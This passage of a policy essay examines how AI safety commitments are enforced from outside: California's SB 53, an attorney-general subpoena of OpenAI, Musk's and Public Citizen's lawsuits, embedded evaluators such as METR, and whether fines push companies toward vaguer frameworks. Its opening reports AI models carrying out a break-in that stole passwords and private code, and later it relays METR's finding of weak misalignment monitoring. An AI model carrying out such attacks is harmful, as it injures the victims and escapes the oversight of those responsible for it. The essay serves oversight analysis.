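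The Hugging Face break-in revealed a larger gap, because California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the incidents that companies must report involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The theft of passwords and private code in the break-in was serious but far less severe. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

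Bonta has broader powers than SB 53 gives him. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, as part of a formal investigation into the break-in and related incidents. He argued that developers whose models carry out cyberattacks "can and should be held legally accountable", according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. No result was public by early December. The subpoena may matter more than any fine, because OpenAI has to answer it and can't choose which facts to disclose.

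At about the same time, OpenAI and other developers agreed with the White House to increase internal oversight and accept independent audits. Those commitments are not binding, so they add written roles but give no one the power to enforce them.

### Lawsuits by Musk and by campaigners

Elon Musk asked a federal court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle OpenAI's for-profit company and order up to $150 billion paid to the foundation (Ruwitch, 2026). No one has sought more drastic remedies against OpenAI. Musk argued that the two men had taken the $38 million he gave to a charity and used it to build a business.

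The nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The case ended before the jurors could consider whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*). It therefore showed that a donor who waits too long cannot hold an AI company to its founding mission, but left open whether a donor who sues in time can.

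But the lawsuit produced more information about OpenAI's internal checks than any regulator has published. Sutskever's memo, Murati's account of Altman's dismissal and Kolter's testimony about delayed models all became public because Musk had the power to demand documents and question witnesses. The disclosures hurt Altman, although he won. They also depended on a plaintiff with a fortune, a grievance and a competing AI company, so lawsuits like this are not a reliable way to oversee an industry.

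In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a wider case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Private plaintiffs under those laws must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which will be difficult when the main harm has not happened yet.

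The nonprofits rely on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, rather than on any written role. If this approach works, chief executives' lawyers will advise them to stop giving such warnings.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers can see much more than a court or a regulator usually does, but only because the companies give them access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed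 scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

There is some evidence that such evaluators speak freely. In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also judged Anthropic's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version. Readers cannot see those examples, so they have to trust METR on that point.

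METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner has legal powers and works for a government that can restrict the bank's business, but METR's staff cannot give the companies orders, and no law obliges OpenAI or Anthropic to keep working with them. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. A critical report that appears three weeks after a release also comes too late to stop it. Evaluators are most useful when they work with someone who can act on their findings. If METR could send its full findings to OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees at the same time as to management, it would give those bodies what Schuett wants auditors to provide.

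### Whether enforcement rewards vaguer text

The strongest objection to relying on outside enforcement is that companies write the text that outsiders enforce. Suppose a company promises three weeks of outside testing before each release, and expects the delay to cost it $200 million. If it skips the tests, California can fine it up to $1 million. The maximum fine is only half a percent of the cost of waiting, so even a certain fine will not by itself make the company wait. The company's lawyers can also remove the risk of a fine, at almost no cost, by changing "will" to "may" in the promise.

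Larger fines would improve compliance with the promises companies still made. If the same company had a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, and the company would do better to wait if it thought the chance of that fine was above about 13%. But it would also have a much stronger reason not to make the promise.

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework with its legally binding Frontier Governance Framework and found the binding one weaker in several respects.

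| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach the Critical level | OpenAI stops further development until it has specified safeguards | No matching promise |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The Safety Advisory Group | It has assigned tasks, including judging thresholds and safeguards | Its recommendations inform a written justification |
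| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered only in some cases |

The binding document is also vague about who is responsible. For European purposes, it gives oversight of severe risks to the board of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. This addresses the code's question about responsibility, but a parent company usually appoints its subsidiary's directors, who are poorly placed to overrule the parent's chief executive. The McDonald's ruling adds to the incentive to be vague. If an officer's duty covers the officer's own area, shareholders can use a document that names one executive as the owner of cyber risk to identify whom to sue.

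OpenAI may have an innocent reason for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal one. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as its foundation and says that the framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A company that keeps a strict voluntary policy alongside a modest legal one may be more careful than a company with only the modest one. The new laws also can't have caused all of the vagueness, because Stelling and colleagues found plenty of it in frameworks from 2025, before California could fine anyone. Still, Anthropic has also published a separate compliance document that critics call weaker than its main policy.

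The law may also reach the voluntary framework to some extent, because SB 53's ban on false statements applies to anything a developer claims about managing catastrophic risk. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework for a model, Bonta could argue that the announcement was misleading. The ban would not penalize OpenAI for deciding to say less.

Governments can make frameworks less vague by deciding what they have to contain. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi 2026), lists how detailed frameworks should be among the questions California still has to settle. The state could require each company to name, for every release of a model above a certain level, the person who decides, the people who must give advice and the body that can overrule the decision. Companies could still choose the arrangement, but they would have to describe it. The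 rule would not ensure a good arrangement, because a founder with a majority of the votes could comply by naming himself as the person who decides and a board he can replace as the body that can overrule him.
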